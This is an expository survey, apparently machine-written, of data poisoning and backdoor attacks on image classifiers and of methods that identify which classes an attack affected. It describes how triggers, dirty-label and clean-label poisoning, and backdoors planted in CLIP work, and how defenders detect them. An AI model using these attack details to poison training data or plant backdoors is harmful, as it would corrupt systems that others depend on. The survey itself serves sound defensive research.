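# Finding which classes a data poisoning attack on an image classifier has affected

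## Poisoning attacks and the classes they affect

Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, the harm is usually uneven across classes. An attack may make the classifier label automobiles as trucks without affecting cats and deer, or it may severely reduce accuracy on a single class. Since 2017, researchers have developed various methods for identifying the affected classes, some using the training data and others using little more than the trained model. Most of these methods deal with backdoors, which are learned rules that make the model assign images containing a certain pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose.

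### How a classifier reaches a decision

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels and has three colour channels, so it consists of 3,072 numbers.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced many of the standard backdoor experiments, describe a neural network as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function φ:

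a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i), where a_0 is the image itself.

The values a_i are the network's activations. The final layer produces one score z_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = e^{z_k} / Σ_j e^{z_j}. The model's decision is the class with the highest probability.

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the total loss over all training images small. The loss for an image is large when the model gives a low probability to its label. This loss is calculated the same way whether or not an attacker supplied the label, so an attacker who can add images to the training set can influence what the model learns.

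### An example: from automobile to truck

In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) copied 1,000 automobile images from the CIFAR-10 training set, added a faint pattern to each copy, labelled the copies "truck" and added them to the 50,000 clean images. In one version, the pattern changed four pixels, each in a single colour channel. In another, it was a chessboard that covered the whole image and changed pixel values by about half a percent of their range, too little for a person to see. The clean automobiles kept their correct label, so a network that fits both groups has to use the pattern to tell them apart.

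Here automobile is the source class, whose images the attack causes the model to misclassify, and truck is the target class, which the model assigns to those images instead. The ordered pair (automobile, truck) is the class pair. The order matters because this backdoor does not make the model classify trucks as automobiles. A dataset with K classes has K(K−1) possible class pairs, so CIFAR-10, with 10 classes, has 90.

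The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training images: 1,000 out of 51,000, or just under 2%. When the trigger is added to source-class test images, the attack success rate is the share that the model assigns to the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead computes the rate over test images in general, which suits an attack on every class but would understate the success of one aimed only at automobiles.

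Across 25 networks that carried the four-pixel backdoor, the attack's average success rate was 97.8%. These networks classified clean test images with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for 25 networks without poisoning. Later attacks needed far fewer images. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, planted one-to-one backdoors in CIFAR-10 models with a 3-by-3-pixel patch and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 50 images. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time, and clean accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 91.6% for the clean models.

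The same paper explains the backdoor using a simplified model in which each class's score is the product of a weight vector and the image. Under several common training methods, this vector is a weighted sum of the class's own training images. Poisoning adds some of the triggered automobile images to the vector for "truck", which raises the truck score of any image with the trigger pattern. Deep networks are not linear, but they behave in roughly the same way. The target class's score depends on both the trigger and the class's intrinsic features, which are the internal features the model uses to recognise ordinary trucks. The scores of other classes depend only on their intrinsic features.

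### Poisoning without a trigger

Some attacks cause errors on ordinary images. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025) distinguishes backdoors from untargeted attacks, which degrade a model's overall performance, and from targeted attacks, which make it fail on particular samples while maintaining its overall performance.

*Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) adapts accuracy-lowering attacks to target individual classes. One attack makes the classifier assign all or most images to a "supplanter" class, which is a target class without a trigger. The other destroys accuracy on a "victim" class and tries to preserve it on the rest. The second attack is harder because poisoned images from only one class tend to affect the others too. Zhao and Lao therefore took equal numbers of images from every class and mislabeled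 only those from the victim class. The other images kept their true labels, and their characteristic features were strengthened.

A defender with labelled test images can see this kind of damage as a drop in accuracy. But a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, so it doesn't show up on a clean test set, which contains no triggers.

### Attacks sorted by the classes they involve

The table uses CIFAR-10's ten classes. "Triggered" means that the image carries the attacker's pattern.

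| Attack | Images that go wrong | Class pairs involved |
|---|---|---|
| Single image | One test image chosen in advance | No pair as a whole |
| Single class | Ordinary images of one class | One source class; the wrong answers may vary |
| One-to-one | Triggered images of one class | 1 |
| Several-to-one | Triggered images of some classes, all sent to one target | 2 to 8 |
| All-to-one | Triggered images of every class except the target | 9 |
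| X-to-X | Triggered images of any set of classes, each with its own assigned target | 1 to 10 |

Attacks on a single image are the least visible at class level. Zhao and colleagues describe an attack by Shafahi and co-authors in which poisoned training images cause one specific test image to be classified in a chosen wrong class, with little effect on anything else. A method that looks for damage to whole classes would find almost nothing in this case.

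A several-to-one attack can have many source classes without including every class. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) used twenty of the dataset's 100 classes as sources for a single target class, with only 30 poisoned images from each source.

X-to-X is the general backdoor attack, and one-to-one, several-to-one and all-to-one attacks are special cases of it. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) defines it by a trigger and a set of source and target class pairs, with only one target for each source, because the same trigger cannot send automobiles both to "truck" and to "ship". It also includes all-to-all attacks, in which every class is a source. Gu and colleagues built one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that made the model classify each triggered digit as the next one up. The model gave the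 attacker's chosen label on more than 99% of triggered images, and its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without poisoning.

The number of possibilities a defender has to consider depends on the form of the attack. With ten classes, there are 10 possible all-to-one attacks and 90 one-to-one attacks. If each class can be left alone or redirected to any of the nine others, there are almost ten billion X-to-X attacks. A defender also can't rule out a pair of classes just because they look different. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of digits with a single bright pixel as the trigger, and the error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%. The attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) also reached a high success rate on all 90 CIFAR-10 pairs.

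These categories describe which classes the attacker intended to affect, but the attack may also affect others. For example, a trigger meant to make the model classify automobiles as "truck" often makes it misclassify images from other classes as "truck" too, an effect known as collateral damage.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

The automobile example is dirty-label poisoning, in which the poisoned images carry a wrong label. Anyone who looked through the images labeled "truck" would find automobiles among them. In clean-label poisoning, the images keep their correct label, so the attacker puts the trigger on real trucks and hopes the model will learn to treat the trigger as a sign of a truck.

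A clean-label attack is harder to achieve, because a model can already recognise a truck without the trigger. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that such attacks may need either noise that mutes the image's own features or a high poisoning rate. A clean-label attack in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) altered 2,500 images, which was half of the target class's training set and 5% of the whole training set. At that overall rate, Yang and colleagues measured 88.5% success for the same type of attack. Their dirty-label patch attack, which used every other class as a source, reached 99.9% at a rate of 0.1%. The two attacks also used different triggers, so labelling does not account for the whole gap.

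An attacker can also combine the two. Yang and colleagues add the trigger to source-class images, which they relabel as the target class, and to images from uninvolved classes, which keep their correct labels. The correctly labelled images train the model to ignore the trigger outside the source classes. This makes the backdoor more precise and harder for detectors to catch.

### What a defender may want to know

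Detecting whether a model is poisoned is a yes-or-no decision. Identifying the target class means choosing among K candidates, and identifying the source classes means deciding, for each remaining class, whether the trigger works on it. A method can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. For example, it may correctly detect poisoning but name the wrong target class, or correctly name "truck" as the target without determining whether "automobile" is a source class.

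For some purposes, it is enough to know that a model is poisoned. Xiang and colleagues advised users in 2019 to discard a poisoned model and get a new one from a more trustworthy supplier. Knowing which classes were affected matters when replacement is impractical or when the user wants to know what happened.

Repair shows most clearly why a defender needs to identify the right source and target classes. The same authors suggest that a defender estimate the trigger, add it to clean source-class images, label those images correctly and train the model a little further on them, so that it unlearns the backdoor. In the running example, these would be automobile images with the trigger added and the label "automobile". A defender who chose the wrong pair of classes might train the model to unlearn a backdoor that doesn't exist, and the real one could remain. In *Improved Activation Clipping for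 Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023), the minimum aim of repair is to keep triggered images out of the target class, and the fuller aim is to return them to their correct class, which is the source class.

Knowing the target class also shortens the search for the poisoned data. In the running example, the poisoned images make up about one in 51 of the training set but one in six of the images labeled "truck". A defender who also knows the source class can look for automobiles among the images labeled "truck".

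The third use is deciding which predictions to doubt. In the example, the backdoor gives no reason to doubt a prediction of "cat", but an image classified as "truck" could be an automobile with a trigger. The defence in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (2021) first infers the target class and estimates the trigger from the trained model, then uses both to examine incoming images.

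### What a defender may hold

A defender with the training data is in the strongest position. Many defences train a network on the suspect data and compare activations among images that share a label, since poisoned images labelled "truck" may form a separate group from the rest. Finding such a group reveals both the target class and the poisoned images. In a dirty-label attack, the defender can then identify the source class by looking at the images. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images do show trucks, so the defender has to try the trigger on other classes to learn which of them it affects.

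The defender often can't get the training data. A company may have bought the model without rights to the data, the data for an old system may be lost, or the model may be part of a phone app. Inspecting a trained model without its training data is called post-training detection. The defender usually has a small set of clean images from every class, 100 per class in the 2019 experiments and as few as 10 in those of Yang and colleagues. These are far too few to train an accurate network from scratch, but they are enough for trigger inversion, a search for the smallest pattern that makes the model classify clean images as a given class. The size of that pattern can serve as a detection statistic, a number that the defender computes for each class or class pair and checks for outliers. The defender can try to answer all three questions with this access, including the one about sources, because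 there are images of each class to test the pattern on.

Xiang and colleagues write in *UMD* that such a defender has no images with the real trigger, no clean model for comparison, and no advance knowledge of how many class pairs the attack involves. Not knowing the number of pairs matters in practice because a detector built for all-to-one attacks may miss a one-to-one attack, even if its search for the trigger is otherwise sound.

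A few methods need only the model. MMBD, which Yang and colleagues use as a baseline, constructs an artificial input for each class that maximizes the margin between that class's score and the next-highest score, and treats an unusually large margin as a sign of a backdoor. Because MMBD produces one margin per class, it can point to a target class. It cannot by itself identify the source classes, because it never tests how the model responds to images from other classes.

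### Adversarial perturbations

Several of the diagnostics use adversarial perturbations, which come from research on a different kind of attack. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by optimisation, that changes the model's decision. Ordinary models are vulnerable to it even if they have not been poisoned.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the usual method. Take an automobile image x with its correct label y, and allow no pixel value to change by more than a small amount ε. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇_x L, gives for each of the 3,072 numbers the direction of change that increases the loss. The quickest attack moves every number by ε in that direction:

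x + ε · sgn(∇_x L(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the model's weights and sgn keeps only the sign. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x^{t+1} = Π(x^t + α · sgn(∇_x L(θ, x^t, y))).

The projection Π moves the image back to the nearest point within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. This form of the attack can lead to any wrong class, and the model's weights determine which one. To target "truck" instead, the attacker replaces y with that label and takes steps that reduce the loss.

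The search is fairly dependable. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered closely. It can also require a lot of computation. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), an accurate measurement of a model's robustness may take thousands of steps.

An adversarial perturbation normally has to be computed separately for each image, whereas a trigger works across a whole class and takes the attacker almost no effort at test time. A common perturbation is a single change that alters the decision for most images of a group. In a clean model, moving a whole class to another class generally takes a much larger change than moving one image. In a poisoned model, the trigger is itself a common perturbation, and often a small one. Trigger inversion depends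 on this difference in size. The difference is not always clear, because some clean models have natural backdoors, which are small patterns that flip one class to another even though nobody planted them.

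## Accuracy and confusion between classes on clean test images

The simplest way to look for affected classes is to run the model on clean, correctly labelled test images and count its errors in each class. This requires no training data and no access to the model's internals. It can expose attacks that cause errors on ordinary images, but it usually misses backdoors.

### Reading a confusion matrix

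Accuracy on a single class, also called the class's recall, is the share of its test images that the model labels correctly. A confusion matrix also shows which wrong labels the model gave. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell gives the number of test images with that true class and predicted class.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes with 1,000 test images each and labels 90% of each class correctly. An attack then reduces accuracy on automobiles to 40% and changes nothing else. The relevant part of the matrix might look like this:

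| True class | Labelled "automobile" | Labelled "truck" | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile, before | 900 | 40 | 60 |
| Automobile, after | 400 | 540 | 60 |
| Truck, before and after | 40 | 900 | 60 |

Overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies r_k, each weighted by the class's share β_k of the test images:

A = Σ_k β_k r_k.

Automobiles make up a tenth of the images and lose 50 points, so overall accuracy falls by only 5 points, from 90% to 85%. The automobile row shows both the damage and its direction, because the classifier now classifies 500 more automobiles as trucks. The truck row has not changed, so per-class accuracy alone would not identify "truck" as the target class, but the truck column does. If 60 images from the other eight classes are also classified as trucks, the column total has risen from 1,000 to 1,500, and only 60% of those images are trucks.

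Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, points out that losing one class can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the data, so the collapse of a rare class has little effect on it. The experiment used sound recordings of traffic, but the same limit applies to images. Relabelling 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as "car" made the model classify 95.7% of test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Cars made up 84% of the recordings, so a model that always answered "car" would have scored almost as well.

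A defender also needs a baseline for the confusion matrix, because clean models confuse some classes more than others. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model labelled 200 test dogs as cats but only 16 airplanes as birds. A high dog-to-cat count is therefore weak evidence of an attack unless a clean model's count is much lower. Some detectors that score pairs of classes adjust their scores for this natural confusion.

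The number of test images per class also limits how small a drop in accuracy is detectable. If the true accuracy on a class is 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 1 point with 1,000 images, 3 points with 100 and 9 points with 10. With ten images per class, a 50-point drop would probably be visible, but a 5-point drop would not.

### Flipped labels

Tolpegin and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their model updates to a central server. They simulated 50 participants. When 40% of them relabelled all their dog images as cats, the model's accuracy on dogs fell to 0%, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

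With 10% of participants malicious, the damage was smaller but had a clear pattern. Accuracy on dogs fell by 6.1 points and accuracy on cats rose by 3.0, while the changes in the other eight classes added up to 0.2 points. The gain for cats makes sense because a model that predicts "cat" more often also classifies more real cats correctly. This gain also hides part of the damage in overall accuracy, which fell by only about 0.3 points. A defender who looks only for falling accuracy would find the source class but miss the rise in another class, which is a clue to the target.

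How often the clean model confused two classes did not reliably predict which attack would do the most damage. In four of the six settings that Tolpegin and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, the airplane-to-bird attack lowered accuracy on airplanes by more points than the dog-to-cat attack lowered accuracy on dogs, although the clean model rarely confused airplanes with birds. This may be partly because the clean model recognised a smaller share of dogs than of airplanes, so the dog class had less accuracy to lose.

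### Attacks aimed at a whole class

Zhao and Lao describe two class-oriented attacks. The supplanter attack moves predictions into the supplanter class's column of the confusion matrix. Their change-to-target rate measures this as the increase in the share of images that the model assigns to that class. The victim attack empties the victim class's diagonal cell, which they measure with the change-from-target rate, the fall in accuracy on a given class.

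Zhao and Lao started from a CIFAR-10 network with 81% accuracy and trained it further on 1,000 images, some of them poisoned. With "airplane" as the target class (the "supplanter") and half of the images poisoned, the test error reached 55.4% and the reported change-to-target rate was 57.1%. Flipping labels alone gave a test error of 30.1% and a rate of 26.5%. The reported rate is about 10% even for an almost unharmed model, apparently because it includes real airplanes. Automobiles and ships were harder to turn into airplanes than other classes were, so the errors were spread unevenly down the airplane column of the confusion matrix.

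A user would notice this attack from overall accuracy alone, and the confusion matrix also shows which class is the supplanter. The victim attack is less obvious. The table shows its results with "truck" as the victim class and "airplane" as the false label.

| Attack | Share of the 1,000 images poisoned | Points lost by trucks | Largest loss in another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim attack | 50% | 51.1 | 5.3 (deer) |
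| Victim attack | 10% | 7.9 | 3.5 (deer) |
| Flipped labels, trucks only | 50% | 8.0 | 2.7 (dog) |
| Flipped labels, all poisoned images | 50% | 18.4 | 32.7 (deer) |

In the strongest version of the victim attack, accuracy fell by an average of about 5.5 points across the ten classes, close to the worked example above. The truck class stands out, and accuracy on airplanes rose by 7.1 points, much as it did for cats in the federated experiment. With 10% poisoning, the gap between trucks and deer was only about four points, which could easily go unnoticed with a small test set.

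The last row shows that the class with the largest loss may not be the intended victim. When Zhao and Lao flipped the labels of poisoned images from every class, deer, frogs and dogs all lost more accuracy than trucks. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the victim attack lowered accuracy on its chosen class by 62 points, but Zhao and Lao found it harder to preserve accuracy on the other classes.

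### Damage that spreads to other classes

The class with the largest loss can also be misleading when a model learns its classes in stages. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time, without keeping images from earlier stages. In one attack, they blurred all the training images of one class in a pair, but left the other class sharp and all the labels correct. The network could easily tell the two classes apart by the blur, so it needed to learn less about what the objects looked like.

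After training, the blurred class's diagonal cell in the confusion matrix for clean test images was almost empty, because the model hardly ever predicted that class. It predicted the partner class far too often. The partner class showed the supplanter pattern and the blurred class showed the reverse, even though no image had a wrong label.

However, with one common training method, the poisoned pair's average accuracy fell by 8.3 points by the end of training, while the classes learned before it lost 18.5 points and those learned after it lost 13.7. A defender who ranked the stages by lost accuracy would suspect the wrong ones. When Pawlak and colleagues trained on all ten classes together, the poisoned pair fell from 93.6% to 46.2% and the other classes hardly changed. The results differ because joint training keeps showing the network clean images of the other classes.

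Smutny (2025) also measured damage outside the poisoned class. The study was mainly about using discriminators, networks trained to judge whether an image looks real, to screen new training images. In an additional experiment, Smutny trained a small classifier on handwritten digits with varying numbers of perturbed images of one class, and recorded accuracy separately for that class and for the others. As the number of perturbed images rose, accuracy fell unevenly on the poisoned class and steadily on the others. Each result was an average of only three runs.

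All of these comparisons depend on clean test images. Developers often set aside part of the incoming data for testing, and that part may be poisoned too. Pawlak and colleagues found that during their attacks, the models' accuracy looked reasonable on such a set but was much lower on clean images.

### Some classes and pairs are easier to attack

Attacks on single images show how much vulnerability can vary between classes. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) made small changes to training images of one class, without changing their labels, so that a particular test image from another class would be classified as theirs. For every combination of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they attacked five test images and trained two models per image, using a tenth of the dataset and poisoning 10% of it.

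The attack succeeded at least sometimes for every pair of classes. Trucks were the hardest images to move out of their class, and frogs were the easiest. "Truck" was also the hardest label to induce, while "automobile", "cat", "deer", "frog" and "horse" tied as the easiest. These rankings are uncertain, since each is based on few images. When Huang and colleagues tried to get twenty airplane images classified as frogs, success varied so much that they concluded that the choice of image mattered more than the choice of classes.

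In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data to try to make a classifier assign each of nine wrong labels to each of 100 airplane images, with eight trials per label. The average success rate was 78.9%. The attack always worked for 59% of the combinations of image and label, but it worked less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

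They then looked for a way to predict the difficulty from clean training alone. Their measure is the share of correct predictions for an image x with true label y over M training runs and N passes through the data:

EPA = (1/MN) Σ_m Σ_n 1{f_{m,n}(x) = y}.

Here f_{m,n} is the model in run m after pass n, and the indicator 1{…} equals one when the prediction is correct. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 runs of 40 passes each. Airplane images that the models had consistently recognised were much harder to attack. The attack success rate was 47.3% for the 50 images with the highest scores and 93.8% for the 50 with the lowest.

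The attack's success also depended on the wrong label it aimed for. For ships, average success was 67% with the hardest label and 93% with the easiest, whereas for cats the range was only 92% to 99%. To predict such differences, Xu and colleagues computed the smallest single change to a clean model's weights, along the gradient for the wrong label, that would make the model give the image that label. This change was usually smaller for the easier label, except for horses and cats.

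Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between EPA and the success of the same attack was only −0.14, so EPA separates extreme cases much better than typical ones. It also failed on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. In one test, the attack succeeded on 25% of the images predicted to be easy to attack and 66% of those predicted to be hard.

The two studies also differ on which class was hardest to attack. Huang and colleagues found it was trucks, while Xu and colleagues, who used a different attack and network, found it was airplanes. A defender therefore can't rely on a fixed list of vulnerable classes, and a class's vulnerability is not evidence that anyone has attacked it.

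### Attacks that leave clean accuracy unchanged

If an attack on a single image makes the model label one of 1,000 automobiles as a truck, accuracy on automobiles falls by 0.1 percentage points and overall accuracy by 0.01, and only if that image is in the test set. Huang and colleagues tested an attack meant to make models classify one bird as a dog, training 72 models at each of three poisoning rates, 0%, 0.5% and 5%. The accuracy curves on the validation images were indistinguishable across the three rates. The curves for the chosen bird separated clearly, and nearly all the models with 5% poisoning misclassified it, but a defender would not know which image to watch.

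Clean test images can also miss an attack when the test set leaves out a whole class. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) describes an attack that adds images from an undeclared class to the training data under the label of a known class. For example, a model meant to recognise only cats, dogs and trucks might learn to classify automobiles as trucks. Its confusion matrix would have no automobile row, so to detect the attack this way, the defender would have to suspect the missing class and add test images of it.

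Backdoors also tend to leave the confusion matrix almost unchanged, because a clean test set contains no triggers. In the earlier automobile example, the attacker added poisoned copies and kept the originals, so the automobile row could remain normal.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusager, 2026) compares backdoors with random label flips on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, using three classifiers simpler than deep networks. The backdoors, triggered by a white 3-by-3-pixel square, succeeded on 96.7% to 100% of triggered images and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 3.3 points. Random label flips lowered one classifier's accuracy by 7.1 points, but another, a random forest, lost at most 0.8 points even when 20% of the labels were wrong. Normal overall accuracy therefore does not rule out backdoors or flipped labels.

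A backdoor can still show up on clean images if the attack leaves too few clean training examples of the source class. In a second experiment, Dahme added a bright patch as a trigger to the images of the 48 relabelled truck recordings. The model then classified 94.9% of test trucks as cars, with or without the patch. The attack had relabelled about a quarter of the truck training examples instead of adding copies, and Dahme concludes that too few clean trucks remained for the model to learn the class. The truck row of a confusion matrix would have exposed this attack, although Dahme lists confusion matrices as unable to detect backdoors.

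A defender who had the trigger could identify the classes affected by most backdoors by adding it to every test image and recomputing the confusion matrix. The new matrix would show which classes' images are now misclassified and which class they are assigned to. Without the trigger, the defender has to find other changes to the images that might expose the same weakness.

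## The classes that adversarial examples fall into

A defender who doesn't have the trigger can still make a model misclassify images by computing adversarial perturbations, and can then count how often the model assigns each wrong class. This test needs clean images and the model's gradients, but not the training data. In some backdoored models, the target class receives far more of these errors than any other class, while in others it receives almost none.

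### Counting where perturbed images land

The defender starts with clean test images that the model classifies correctly and runs projected gradient descent on each, without aiming at a particular wrong class. On CIFAR-10, if the resulting adversarial examples were spread evenly, each of the nine wrong classes would receive about 11% of them. A class with a much larger share may be the attack's target class.

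*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) counted how many of 10,000 adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 fell into each class. In a clean model, the examples spread about evenly over the classes. In models with a backdoor called WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, at least 40% fell into the target class, whichever of the ten classes that was. The target was also the most common class for two other triggers, a faint picture blended into the whole image (Blended) and a pattern of wavy stripes (SIG). The result held for all-to-one and all-to-all attacks, and on a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes.

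These conditions favoured the test. The poisoning rate was 10%, and Mu and colleagues chose the perturbation settings separately for each backdoor attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. In the all-to-one attacks, every class except the target was also a source. The signal could be much weaker in a one-to-one attack. Suppose a backdoor causes the model to classify 40% of perturbed automobiles as "truck", compared with the usual 11% for each of the other eight classes. The truck share over all nine classes would be only about 14%. A defender who counted each true class separately would notice the high truck share for automobiles, much as in a confusion matrix.

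### Why the target class can attract them

Mu and colleagues suggest that training on triggered images creates "backdoor neurons", internal units that respond to the trigger and raise the target class's score. Activating these units is one quick way for an adversarial perturbation to increase the loss. The perturbation then works partly like a trigger, even though it was found without one.

To test this, they compared activations just before the final layer. For WaNet, the distance between adversarial examples and triggered images was 48.1 when they computed the examples on a clean model and 15.9 when they computed them on the backdoored one. For the striped trigger, the distance fell from 135.9 to 78.2.

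They also proved a result for a simplified classifier whose scores are linear in the image, with a trigger that adds a fixed pattern P. It gives a lower bound on the proportion of an adversarial perturbation's length that lies along P. When the classifier separates its clean training images by a very wide margin, the bound approaches

(√2 − 1) / √((√2 − 1)² + 1) ≈ 0.38.

A random direction in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would typically have a proportion of about 0.02, so the perturbation is much more closely aligned with the trigger than it would be by chance. However, the bound allows an angle of up to 67.5 degrees between them, so the perturbation may not look much like the trigger.

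Repair experiments gave indirect support. Mu and colleagues trained the WaNet model further on correctly labelled adversarial examples, none of which contained the trigger, and then on clean images. The attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, whereas further training on clean images alone reduced it only to 12.8%.

### Fool rate and fool concentration

A trigger works on many images, so a perturbation that resembles one should do the same. Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, turned this idea into two measures. They compute a perturbation δ_j for each of n clean images and add every perturbation to every image. The fool rate is the share of these combinations in which the model changes its answer:

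FR = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j 1{f(x_i + δ_j) ≠ f(x_i)}.

The fool concentration is the largest share that changes to any one class k:

FC = max_k (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j 1{f(x_i + δ_j) = k and f(x_i) ≠ k}.

In their example, the model's prediction changes for all three perturbed images, and two of the three get the same new class, so the fool rate is 1 and the fool concentration is 2/3. If the three images had each got a different new class, the fool rate would still be 1, but the fool concentration would be 1/3.

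Huster and Ekwedike first tried the measures on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Two clean networks both had fool rates of 0.08, with concentrations of 0.02 and 0.03. Eight poisoned networks, covering four triggers, had fool rates from 0.30 to 0.81 and concentrations from 0.15 to 0.77. With a watermark trigger in a convolutional network, both measures were 0.31, so nearly all the images whose predicted class changed went to one class, compared with only about half with a checkerboard trigger.

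They then used models from TrojAI, a US government programme that publishes clean and poisoned networks for testing detectors. These networks classify artificial traffic signs, and their triggers are coloured polygons or photo filters. A detector based on fool concentration separated poisoned from clean models with an AUC of 0.87 in the first round, 0.85 in the second and 0.83 in the third. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. When they calibrated the detector on one round and tested it on another, the AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.88.

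Fool concentration distinguished poisoned models from clean ones better than fool rate did, which suggests that the class adversarial examples fall into helps reveal poisoning beyond what the number of errors shows. The class k that gives the maximum is also a natural guess at the attack's target class. But Huster and Ekwedike tested only whether a model was poisoned, so their results do not show how often that guess would be right.

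### Vision transformers and larger sets of classes

Later tests showed a less regular pattern. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied networks that divide an image into patches and process the patches together. They downloaded models with known backdoors and ran five steps of projected gradient descent on clean images, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. The table gives the share of 3,200 perturbed images that the model assigned to the target class at a poisoning rate of 10%. Each percentage comes from a single model. Tiny-ImageNet is a dataset with 200 classes.

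| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Fixed patch | 19.6% | 7.6% | – |
| TrojanNN | Fixed patch | 17.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Blended | Faint picture over the whole image | 19.5% | 0.2% | – |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 37.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| SSBA | Faint pattern specific to each image | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.5% |
| BPP | Reduced range of colour values | 20.5% | 41.5% | – |
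| Input-aware | Pattern that varies with the image | – | 0.0% | – |
| Even spread over the wrong classes | | 11.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

On CIFAR-10, every target class received more than an even share of the perturbed clean images, although none reached the 40% that Mu and colleagues reported. On CIFAR-100, four of the seven target classes received less than an even share, so a defender who chose the most common landing class in those cases would have named the wrong one. Weak backdoors do not explain these failures. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the Blended, SSBA and TrojanNN attacks each succeeded on at least 98% of triggered CIFAR-100 images, yet less than 1% of perturbed clean images landed in their target classes.

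The counts could also differ greatly between two models poisoned with the same attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, 69.5% of perturbed images fell into the SSBA target class at a poisoning rate of 10%, but only 3.8% did at a rate of 5%. The attack itself succeeded about 99% of the time in both models.

Karayalçin and colleagues also examined whether the images that reached the target class got there through the backdoor. Because they had the real triggers, they could compute the model's "backdoor direction", which is the average difference in activations between triggered and clean versions of the same images. They then measured how closely each perturbation's effect on the activations aligned with this direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a middle layer of the CIFAR-100 models, the average alignment for WaNet was 0.72 for images that reached the target class and −0.18 for the rest. For BPP, the averages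 were 0.84 and 0.21, and for BadNet, both were 0.08.

The trigger's visibility may explain this. A faint change to the whole image can imitate slight warping or a small loss of colour detail, but a limit of 8/255 per pixel rules out a bright patch like BadNet's. The BadNet target class received well over an even share of the adversarial examples, but the backdoor does not seem to have caused most of those classifications.

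### Classes that attract errors naturally

Some classes receive many adversarial examples even when no attacker has targeted them, so a high count can suggest the wrong class. For BadNet and WaNet on CIFAR-100, Karayalçin and colleagues found that other classes received shares of the adversarial examples similar to the target's. They concluded that the target was over-represented mainly in datasets with few classes.

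Using more images would not solve this problem. An even spread would put about 32 of the 3,200 perturbed images in each wrong CIFAR-100 class, with a standard error of about 6. The BadNet attack's target class received 243, more than sampling error can explain. But if several unattacked classes also receive that many, the even spread is the wrong baseline. A better baseline would be the counts from a similar clean model, but a defender seldom has one.

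A study of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, shows the same difficulty. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a short text for each candidate class. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, planted six different backdoors in copies of the model, all with "mushroom" as the target and most with a poisoning rate of 0.3%. They computed one universal perturbation for each model, meaning a single change designed to cause errors on all images, and added it to 50,000 images from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their method then names the class whose share of predictions rises most:

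y_t = argmax_y (P_adv(y) − P_clean(y)).

The rises below are in percentage points.

| Attack | Rise for "mushroom" | Next-largest rise |
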